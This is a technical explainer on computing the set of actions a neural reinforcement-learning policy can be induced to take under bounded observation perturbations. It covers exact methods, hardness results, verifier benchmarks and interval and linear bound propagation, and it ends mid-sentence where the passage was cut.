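# Computing the set of actions a neural policy can be induced to take under bounded state perturbation

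## What is the set of actions an attacker can induce?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It learns a policy, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and a change to the input that no person would notice can flip a neural network's output. Suppose a faulty sensor or an attacker can alter the observation by some limited amount. The actions the policy might then take in a given situation form the reachable-action set. Computing this set, even approximately, shows what a misled policy could and could not do at that moment.

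### Policies and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$ and collects $R(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves on to $s_{t+1}$. The aim is a large discounted total:

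$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The Q-function of a policy $\pi$, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total reward if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

A network can fill either role. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a common choice for video games, the network estimates the Q-function. It takes in a state and returns one number per action, and the policy picks the action with the largest number, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. This works only with a finite list of actions. A robot whose action is a vector of joint torques has no such list, so methods like proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a network to output the mean of a normal distribution, from which the action is sampled during training.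 Agents usually act with some randomness while they learn, to explore, and deterministically once deployed, as *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out. That paper introduces WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), a training method built on the reachable-action set. The set describes the deterministic policy used in deployment, and a randomised policy needs a different treatment.

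### What the attacker may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, wrote down the version of the problem that most later work uses, and named it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows. The environment is in its true state $s_t$. The attacker replaces it with some nearby $\tilde{s}_t$, and the policy, which has no other input, outputs $\pi(\tilde{s}_t)$. The environment then pays the reward for that action in $s_t$ and moves on from $s_t$. Nothing in the world has changed except the action. Their illustration is a car that plans its route from a GPS reading: the road and the wall stay where they were, but the car steers for a position it does not occupy. (A separate literature studies attackers who alter the environment itself, by changing a mass or a friction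 coefficient, for example.)

The attacker's freedom has a limit, $\epsilon$, which applies afresh at every step. The permitted observations form the perturbation ball

$$B_\epsilon(s) = \{\tilde{s} : \max_i |\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon\},$$

so every coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$, and all of them may move at once. This way of measuring distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and in two dimensions the "ball" is a square. For images with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 1/255$ lets each pixel shift by one of the 256 brightness levels. That can be plenty. At this budget Zhang and colleagues took an ordinary DQN that won every point at the Atari game Pong (a score of 21) and made it lose every point ($-21$).

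A single $\epsilon$ suits pixels better than robot observations, which mix positions, angles and torques on different scales. Zhang and colleagues normalise the coordinates first. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) instead gives each coordinate its own limit, which is zero where the attacker has no access.

The reachable-action set does not depend on what the attacker knows, because it covers every error inside the ball, whatever its cause. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), like most of the literature, assumes an attacker who has a copy of the policy network. An attacker without a copy might never find the damaging observation, but a broken sensor could still produce it by accident.

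This is still the usual set-up. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbed observations among the most heavily studied attacks in the field, and the same $\ell_\infty$ ball appears in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026).

The ball is centred on the true state $s$, not on the observation $\tilde{s}$. A deployed agent receives only $\tilde{s}$ and can infer only that $s$ lies within $\epsilon$ of it. Everett and colleagues built a defence on that inference. For each action, their agent computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's Q-value over the ball around the observation, then takes the action with the highest bound. This method accounts for the states the agent might be in, whereas the reachable-action set contains the actions the agent might take in a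 given true state. Computing that set therefore requires the true state, which a simulator supplies during training and testing but a deployed agent generally lacks.

### The definition

For a deterministic policy $\pi$, Liang and colleagues define

$$A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s) = \{a \in A : \pi(\tilde{s}) = a \text{ for some } \tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)\}.$$

The set contains every action the policy outputs for some observation in the ball. It always includes $\pi(s)$, because the attacker can leave the observation unchanged, and it never shrinks as the budget $\epsilon$ grows. It depends on the policy, the state and the budget, but not on the rewards or on how the environment responds.

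When actions are discrete, $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ is a subset of a finite list, and computing it means checking whether the attacker can induce each action on the list. When actions are continuous, it is a region of action space. If the network is continuous, this region is connected, but it need not be a box or even convex.

The set is worth having because it takes the observation out of the attacker's problem. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe an attacker who searches the ball for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest true value. The observation enters that search only through the action it causes, so

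$$\min_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s})) = \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

The left side is a search over all the pixels of a game screen, while the right side is a comparison of at most 18 numbers, because the action list that Sun and colleagues give for Atari has 18 entries. The difficulty is now in finding out which of those 18 actions belong to the set.

### A policy with one threshold

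An example controller reads the distance to the vehicle in front, brakes if the reading is below 10 metres, and accelerates otherwise. The table lists the readings an attacker can produce and the set of actions they can induce, for three true distances and two perturbation budgets.

| True distance | Readings, $\epsilon = 1$ | $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$, $\epsilon = 1$ | Readings, $\epsilon = 2.5$ | $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$, $\epsilon = 2.5$ |
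|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 6 to 8 | {brake} | 4.5 to 9.5 | {brake} |
| 9.5 m | 8.5 to 10.5 | {brake, accelerate} | 7 to 12 | {brake, accelerate} |
| 12 m | 11 to 13 | {accelerate} | 9.5 to 14.5 | {brake, accelerate} |

At 7 metres, neither budget is large enough to change the controller's action. At 12 metres, the second action enters the set as soon as $\epsilon$ exceeds 2, the distance to the threshold. The set does not show which action is harmful. Accelerating at 9.5 metres could cause a crash, while braking at 12 metres is probably just a nuisance.

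A continuous version of the controller might set its acceleration to half the reading minus 5. At a true distance of 12 metres, the set is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 for $\epsilon = 1$, and from $-0.25$ to 2.25 for $\epsilon = 2.5$. We can read off the ends of each interval because the output rises steadily with the input, but we can't do this for a network with thousands of inputs.

### Sets that are too large and sets that are too small

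In practice, then, people approximate $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ and need to know whether the approximation may include unreachable actions or miss reachable ones. An over-approximation contains every reachable action and possibly some unreachable ones, while an under-approximation contains only actions shown to be reachable and may miss others.

If an action is absent from an over-approximation, no observation in the ball can induce it. If an action is in an under-approximation, some observation does induce it, and whoever computed the set can normally produce that observation. An action absent from an under-approximation may still be inducible. For example, someone who tests the threshold controller at 12 metres with $\epsilon = 2.5$, but tries only the readings 12 and 14.5, will see it accelerate both times and miss the braking. Similarly, an action in an over-approximation may not be inducible.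 Someone who works with $\epsilon = 1$ but rounds the error up to 3 metres for convenience will list braking as possible when it is not.

Network bounding derives guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs over the whole ball, which gives an over-approximation of the set of actions an attacker can induce. Searching the ball for a harmful observation, typically by following the network's gradient, gives an under-approximation. Zhang and colleagues used both methods to train their agents, and warn that what a search finds can be far from the true extreme.

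Their Pong results show how wide the undecided zone can get. They trained one DQN for robustness using bounds and another using gradient search. Neither dropped a point under a ten-step gradient attack at $\epsilon = 1/255$. For the first, they could prove from the bounds that no permitted perturbation would change the action in any frame, so the over-approximation always contained a single action. They could not prove this in any frame for the second DQN, or for the ordinary DQN, which lost every point. A policy whose over-approximation contains several actions can therefore either fail under attack or be unharmed by it.

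### Where the idea came from

Zhang and colleagues' framework, first posted in March 2020, defines a perturbation ball but not a set of actions. To compute a policy's value under the strongest attacker, they take a minimum over observations. Everett and colleagues, in work dating back to 2019, had already propagated a ball of inputs through a Q-network, but they did so to bound the value of each action.

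The set appears in the first version (August 2020) of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel, 2020), which introduced the RADIAL training method. Two of the paper's algorithms for evaluating a trained agent include the step "Calculate set of possible actions". According to the paper, certified output bounds yield a superset of the actions possible under worst-case perturbation.

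In 2021, Sun and colleagues studied the question from the attacker's side. They argued that perturbing a policy's observations amounts to replacing the policy with a different one, and they defined the set of all policies that a bounded attacker can bring about in this way. If the original policy is deterministic, the attacker chooses one action from $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ at each state $s$, so this set combines the reachable-action sets of all states. Sun and colleagues judged the set of policies hard to compute and searched for strong attacks instead. The following year, the same four people, with Liang as first author, published WocaR-RL, which gave the per-state set its symbol and used the set in training.

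### Why a small set can still be dangerous

A policy whose actions barely change under attack can still be unsafe, so the size of $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ is not enough to measure risk. Liang and colleagues open their paper with an example in which two policies walk home across a field that contains a bomb. Both arrive safely without an attacker, but the first keeps well clear of the bomb and the second passes right beside it. Suppose training has made both networks so steady that an attacker can turn the walker by at most a couple of degrees. That turn can still be enough to take the second walker into the bomb, though it has almost no effect on the first walker's safety.

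Andam and colleagues corrected a constant in an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues that bounds how much return a policy can lose to the strongest attacker. The corrected bound is $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average shift in the policy's action probabilities, measured from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 20,000, but a policy can lose at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the average shift is below 0.005.

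A large set of inducible actions can also overstate the harm an attacker can do. Liang and colleagues trained a DQN on Pong and looked for the states in which the best and worst actions differ most in value. The state they show has the ball close to the agent's paddle. At other moments the choice of action hardly matters, so an attacker who could induce every action would gain very little.

The damage can also build up over several steps. Sun and colleagues describe one attacker who only keeps the agent from taking its best action at each step, and another who leads the agent into a trap over many steps. The second attacker does more harm, perhaps without ever inducing an action that looks bad when it happens. Finding the worst outcome over a whole episode requires chaining the reachable actions from state to state, which Liang and colleagues do with their worst-attack Bellman operator.

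## Can the set be computed exactly?

For most neural policies, $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ can be computed exactly because the networks are piecewise linear. However, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### A policy made of linear pieces

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. A unit is called active if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on unchanged, and inactive if its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. So once we know which units are active, the whole network is a single affine function of the observation, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

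A lane-keeping policy with two actions, "hold" and "correct", shows the effect. It reads the car's offset $u$ from the lane centre in metres and has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0,u)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,-u)$. The score of "correct" exceeds the score of "hold" by the margin

$$m(u) = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5,$$

so the policy corrects when it reads an offset of more than 1.5 metres to either side. If the true offset is zero and $\epsilon = 1$, the possible readings run from $-1$ to 1 and fall into two regions. To the right of zero the margin is $u - 1.5$, and to the left it is $-u - 1.5$. A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the margin never exceeds $-0.5$ and the set is {hold}. With $\epsilon = 2$ the margin reaches 0.5 at both ends, and both actions belong to the set.

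With more inputs, each unit in the first layer cuts the ball along a flat surface, and later layers cut the pieces again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer. Within any piece found so far, the input to each unit of the next layer is a linear function of the observation, so the algorithm can find where that input changes sign and cut the piece there. It then discards empty fragments and records each remaining polytope (a region with flat sides) with the linear function that holds on it.

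If actions are continuous, the policy maps each polytope in the ball to a polytope in action space, and $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ is the union of these images. This union can be nonconvex. Suppose the two hidden units above drove two motors with the commands $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$, which equal $u$ and $|u|$. For readings from $-1$ to 1, the reachable set would be a V made of two line segments, and almost every point of a box drawn around it would be unreachable. If actions are discrete, we test whether an action is reachable by checking each polytope for a point where that action scores at least as high as every other. These conditions are linear, so each check is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

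Some verification tools carry the pieces through the network as star sets. A star set has the form $\{c + V\alpha : C\alpha \le d\}$: a centre $c$, some directions (the columns of $V$), and linear constraints on the coefficients $\alpha$. A linear layer changes only $c$ and $V$. At a ReLU whose input takes both signs within the star, the tool splits the star into two copies. One copy gains the constraint that the input is at least zero, while the other gains the opposite constraint and has that unit's value set to zero. After the last layer, the union of the stars is the exact output set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes one such tool, NNV, whose exact mode can also construct every input that violates a requirement. For a policy, that would give all the observations that trigger a particular action,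 which is more than we need to compute the reachable-action set.

The number of regions limits both methods. A network with $d$ inputs and $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of $n$ units can have on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. A small ball will intersect far fewer regions, but the number is not known in advance.

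### One feasibility question per action

When actions are discrete, we can skip the list of regions and ask about each action separately: does the ball contain an observation at which action $a$ scores highest? A mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, expresses this exactly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the standard encoding of a ReLU. Let $t_j$ be the input to unit $j$, $y_j$ its output, and $r_j$ the negative part that the unit cuts off. The program looks for an observation $\tilde{s}$ and values of the other variables such that

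$$|\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every coordinate } i,$$

$$t_j = y_j - r_j, \quad 0 \le y_j \le M_j^+(1 - z_j), \quad 0 \le r_j \le M_j^- z_j, \quad z_j \in \{0,1\} \quad \text{for every unit } j,$$

$$Q_a \ge Q_b \quad \text{for every other action } b.$$

Each $t_j$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and each $Q$ is the same kind of sum over the last hidden layer. The binary variable $z_j$ determines whether the unit is active. If $z_j = 0$, $r_j$ must be zero, so $y_j = t_j$ and the unit is active. If $z_j = 1$, $y_j$ must be zero and $t_j$ cannot be positive. The constants $M_j^+$ and $M_j^-$, which come from network bounding, must be large enough that $t_j$ always lies between $-M_j^-$ and $M_j^+$.

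Those same bounds remove many of the switches. If the lower bound on $t_j$ is at least zero, the unit is active throughout the ball and $z_j$ is 0. If the upper bound is at most zero, $z_j$ is 1. Only units whose bounds lie on both sides of zero need a binary variable. With $k$ such units, there are at most $2^k$ combinations to consider, and $k$ usually rises with $\epsilon$ because a wider ball widens the bounds.

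The action $\pi(s)$ is in the set already, so a policy with 18 actions needs at most 17 of these programs. (The program counts a tie as a win. It can therefore admit an action that only ever ties for first place and that the policy's tie-breaking rule would never pick.)

### Branch and bound

A solver rarely needs to try all $2^k$ combinations. Branch and bound discards whole groups of them at once, and the search for an observation that triggers action $a$ goes as follows:

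1. Compute a guaranteed upper limit on the margin of $a$ over its rivals across the whole ball. If the limit is negative, $a$ is unreachable and the work is done.
2. Otherwise, look for an observation at which the policy really does output $a$. If one turns up, $a$ is reachable.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the problem in two. The usual split takes one undecided ReLU and treats it as active in one half and inactive in the other.
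4. Repeat from step 1 in each half, with the new constraint included. Drop any half whose limit is negative or whose constraints contradict each other.

If every subproblem is ruled out, no observation in the ball can induce $a$. The procedure must end because a subproblem with no undecided units is linear, so a linear program can solve it exactly.

In the lane-keeping policy with $\epsilon = 1$, the simplest bound treats the two hidden units separately. Each can be as large as 1, so the upper bound on the margin is $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which does not rule out "correct". But the units can't both be large, because one needs a positive reading and the other a negative one. We can account for this by splitting the problem into two cases, depending on whether $h_1$ is active. If $h_1$ is active, $u$ is at least zero, so $h_2$ is zero and the bound falls to $-0.5$. The bound is also $-0.5$ if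 $h_1$ is inactive, so a single split proves that "correct" is unreachable.

A tool can also split the ball in half along one coordinate, which works best when the network has few inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### What the hardness results say

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given region. Deciding whether a bounded perturbation can induce a policy to take a particular action is a case of this problem. NP-completeness means that someone with the right hint can check a "yes" quickly, but no known method answers every instance in time polynomial in its size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

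Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that a "yes" is quick to check, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it. That fails if the only suitable inputs have an enormous number of digits, which they had not ruled out. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active. This leaves a linear program, so if a suitable input exists, one of reasonable length does too. The other half of the proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, as a network. The encoding accepted some real-valued inputs that corresponded to no assignment of true and false. Sälzer and Lange fixed this, as did Katz and colleagues in a later version.

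Finding $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ is NP-hard even for a two-action ReLU policy with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, over any input region that contains an open set. The result applies here because a perturbation ball contains an open set, and with two actions the only output we need is the margin between their scores.

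These results describe how the worst case grows as networks get larger without limit, but a controller with five sensors is one fixed network. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Froese and colleagues show the same when the number of inputs $d$ and the number of layers $\ell$ are fixed, with a running time of about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. They also show that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Neither result helps much in practice, because a polynomial running time with an exponent of 30 is still infeasible in the worst case.

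*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that networks built to be hard to verify can remain hard after a little random noise is added to their weights. The networks encode 3-SAT with four ReLUs per clause, and the noise added to every weight has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005. With $m$ clauses, verifying the noisy network still gives the correct 3-SAT answer with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. Soltanalian notes that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

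Even networks built to be hard are manageable at moderate sizes. One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, and four tools solved all 100 instances. The theory rules out a method that is fast on every network, but we can infer little from it about how hard a particular controller with a few hundred units will be.

### Searching for actions from the inside

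A single observation in the ball that triggers an action proves that the action is reachable. The simplest way to find one is to sample the ball at random and record which actions the policy takes, but this works badly when the ball has thousands of dimensions and only a small part of it triggers the action.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more directed search. It starts at some observation in the ball and computes how the margin of the target action changes with each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate by a small step to raise the margin, pulls back any coordinate that has left the ball, and runs the policy again. It stops if the policy outputs the target action, and otherwise continues or restarts from a new point.

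Zhang and colleagues trace attacks on reinforcement learning from a single gradient step against Atari policies to multi-step searches guided by a critic, a network that estimates the long-run value of actions. These attacks are designed to cause damage, so they tend to return one bad action and leave the rest untested. Finding the full set this way requires a separate search for each action not yet seen.

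A gradient search can miss an action that the policy can be induced to take. If the lane-keeping car has a true offset of 0.2 metres and $\epsilon = 1.6$, readings can range from $-1.4$ to 1.8. Of these, only readings above 1.5 trigger "correct". A search that starts at $-0.3$ moves left, because that raises the margin, and gets stuck at $-1.4$ with a margin of $-0.1$. A restart from the right-hand side finds the action at once.

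Real searches also miss violations. The competition includes SoundnessBench, a set of problems with violations hidden to make them hard for gradient search to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries to prove the property from bounds without splitting, found none of these violations, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

With continuous actions, each successful search finds one point of the set. If the action is a single number and the network is continuous, every action between two reachable ones is also reachable, so two points give a whole interval. This fails in higher dimensions. In the V-shaped example, the commands $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are reachable but their midpoint, $(0,1)$, is not. Joining the discovered points can therefore add actions that no observation produces, in which case the result is no longer an under-approximation.

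### Closing in from both sides

Write $U(s)$ for the actions found by search and $O(s)$ for the actions that the bounds fail to exclude. Then

$$U(s) \subseteq A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s) \subseteq O(s).$$

If the two outer sets agree, they give the exact set without any branching. If they differ, the actions in $O(s)$ but not in $U(s)$ are the ones whose status is unknown. Taking the lowest value over each set gives a bracket on the harm an attacker can do at this step:

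$$\min_{a \in O(s)} Q(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)} Q(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in U(s)} Q(s,a).$$

How far the undecided actions could lower the minimum value is often more useful to know than how many there are. Suppose bounds exclude 11 of 18 actions, search finds three that can be induced, and four remain undecided. If the lowest value among the three found is 5, and three of the undecided actions have values above 5, those three cannot change the minimum. Branch and bound then needs to check only the fourth to determine the minimum.

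### What current verifiers can settle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs all tools on cloud machines of similar cost, with a time limit for each question. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The best tools in both years combined linear relaxation, which bounds the network's outputs, with branch and bound on graphics processors.

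The benchmark closest to a discrete policy is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers and five outputs, and the lowest output determines the advisory. The benchmark's 186 verification questions once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all of them within the 116-second limit for each, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most. One of the harder questions took the three tools between 13 and 18 seconds. A policy of this size has at most four uncertain actions in any state, so its exact reachable-action set should usually take seconds to compute. A small perturbation ball ought to be easier to check than the ACAS Xu questions, which cover whole portions of the state space.

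SuperSimple's results show how much depends on the splitting. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool | Settled by search and bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Cersyve, safety of control systems | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
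| CIFAR-100, image classification | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 9,408 | 200 | 178 | 35 |

On ACAS Xu, the search found 38 of the 47 violations, but the bounds proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold. If that pattern carries over to policies, most undecided actions are unreachable, and the bounds are too loose to exclude them.

Network size is a poor predictor of difficulty. The quadrotor benchmark's network has 275 parameters, but only two tools solved all 80 questions, and no other tool solved more than nine. On an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions. The number of undecided ReLUs and how close the margin is to zero probably matter more.

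Policies that take images as input are still a problem. The two image benchmarks in the table overstate the difficulty somewhat, because their designers removed cases that simple bounds could already prove. In a fuller test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per question and ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions, and on 14% for the worst network. A game-playing policy with 18 actions could require answers to up to 17 such questions in every frame.

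Even an exact answer may not hold for the deployed policy, because many verification methods assume real-number arithmetic while the policy computes with rounded numbers. An action that scores highest by a tiny margin in theory may therefore not be the one the policy chooses. The competition organisers now run every reported violation through a reference copy of the network, and they do not penalise output discrepancies of up to $10^{-4}$. Software errors are another risk. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner.

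These running times are acceptable for testing a small controller in selected states, but too long for training. A training run of one million steps, with 17 queries per step at one second each, would spend 197 days on queries. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) instead compute an enclosure of the output set in a single pass through the network, citing the NP-hardness of computing the exact set.

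## How do network bounds enclose the policy's outputs?

Network bounding replaces the search over observations with one calculation on the whole perturbation ball. After each layer it keeps a simple shape that is certain to contain every value the layer can produce. Methods differ mainly in the shape they use, and a toy policy with three actions is enough to show what each one gives up. The policy observes a single number $s$ and scores its actions as

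$$Q(\text{left}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \quad Q(\text{stay}) = 1.25, \quad Q(\text{right}) = 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s).$$

The true state is 0 and $\epsilon = 1$, so the reading $s$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1. The score of "left" is $s+1$ for negative readings and 1 for positive ones, so its exact range is $[0,1]$. The exact range of "right" is $[0,1.5]$.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for each unit, so the enclosing set is a box. The idea comes from interval arithmetic. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that such crude bounds were good enough to train large networks with proven robustness.

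Suppose the inputs $z_j$ to a linear layer lie in known intervals with centres $\mu_j$ and radii $r_j$ (half the width). Then $z_j = \mu_j + r_j\delta_j$ for some $\delta_j$ between $-1$ and 1, and output $i$ of the layer is

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\mu_j + b_i + \sum_j W_{ij} r_j \delta_j.$$

The last sum is largest when every $\delta_j$ has the same sign as its weight, and it then equals $\sum_j |W_{ij}| r_j$. So the new centres and radii are

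$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. For the perturbation ball, the centre is $s$ and every radius is $\epsilon$.

The ReLU activation never decreases as its input rises, so an input in $[l,u]$ gives an output in $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. Tanh, sigmoid and any other increasing function can be bounded the same way, by applying the function to both endpoints.

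In the example, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. Their inputs lie in $[0,2]$ and $[-1,1]$, so $h_1$ is in $[0,2]$ and $h_2$ is in $[0,1]$. These output intervals have centres 1 and 0.5 and radii 1 and 0.5. The score for "Left" is $h_1 - h_2$, so its interval has centre $0.5$ and radius $1.5$. IBP therefore encloses the score in $[-1,2]$, which is three times as wide as the exact range.

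As with the lane-keeping policy, the box doesn't capture that both units depend on the same reading. A score of 2 would require $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$, but $h_1$ reaches 2 only at $s = 1$, where $h_2$ is 1. The score for "right" uses only one unit, so IBP computes its range exactly.

### Lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which preserves much of that dependence. It encloses each output between two linear functions of the observation and computes numerical bounds from them only at the end.

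Only the undecided ReLUs cost any accuracy. Each of them has an input $t$ that ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, and gets a line above it and a line below it:

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(t - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

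To bound a score from below, we start at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. Each undecided unit with a positive weight is replaced by its lower line, and each one with a negative weight by its upper line, because subtracting something larger gives something smaller. Now the score has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs to those units. Those inputs are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's units, so we substitute them in and repeat the step one layer further back. After the last substitution only the observation is left:

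$$Q_a(\tilde{s}) \;\ge\; w \cdot \tilde{s} + d \quad \text{for every } \tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s).$$

Minimising a linear function over the ball needs no search. Each coordinate moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the total, so the minimum is

$$w \cdot s + d - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

For the upper bound, the two lines swap roles and the last term gets a plus sign.

In the example, $h_1$ has an input that is never negative, so $h_1 = s+1$ exactly. Only $h_2$ is undecided, with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, which gives $\alpha s \le h_2 \le 0.5(s+1)$. For "left" this means

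$$0.5(s+1) \;\le\; Q(\text{left}) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)s + 1.$$

The left side has its minimum, 0, at $s = -1$, and the right side has its maximum, $2 - \alpha$, at $s = 1$. The enclosure is therefore $[0,2]$ when the slope $\alpha$ is 0, and $[0,1]$, which is the exact range, when $\alpha$ is 1.

Slope 1 is the worse choice for "right", where the lower bound is $1.5\alpha s$, which falls to $-1.5\alpha$. With slope 1 the enclosure is $[-1.5, 1.5]$, twice as wide as the one from IBP, because a line of slope 1 through the origin goes below zero and a ReLU's output never does.

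In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues pick whichever of the two slopes leaves less area between the line and the ReLU: 1 if $u \ge |l|$, and 0 otherwise. On two image classifiers with 1,024 units per layer, CROWN certified $\ell_\infty$ perturbations 21% and 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. In the toy example the areas are equal, so the rule selects slope 1, which is perfect for "left" and bad for "right".

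Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so each bound on each score can use its own. Using slope 1 for the upper bound on "left" and slope 0 for the lower bound on "right" makes both ranges exact. Many current verifiers improve the slopes by gradient steps, and the α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes. Slope 0 throughout is a safe default. The linear bounds it gives are provably tighter than those from IBP, as *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) points out, although in the toy example they are the same for "right".

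Policies for continuous control often use tanh, which has no straight pieces. CROWN bounds it with tangents and chords. Where the curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a chord below, and where it bends upwards the two swap. If the input can take both signs, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point CROWN finds by binary search. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this method took about 20% longer than the ReLU version.

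### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a box that has been stretched, sheared and flattened by a linear map. It has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are called generators:

$$\{c + G\beta : \text{every } \beta_k \in [-1,1]\}.$$

The perturbation ball is the zonotope with centre $s$ and generators $\epsilon I$, one per coordinate. A linear layer maps a zonotope with centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$ exactly to one with centre $Wc + b$ and generator matrix $WG$. Units share the coefficients $\beta_k$, so if two units both depend on the first coordinate of the observation, both contain $\beta_1$, and a later subtraction can cancel it.

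An undecided ReLU needs an enclosure that is again a zonotope. The standard construction uses two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, the lower one through the origin. The unit then equals the line midway between them plus an error of at most half the gap, and a new generator represents that error. For $h_2$ the lines are $0.5s$ and $0.5s + 0.5$, so with $s = \beta_1$ we have $h_2 = 0.5\beta_1 + 0.25 + 0.25\beta_2$, and

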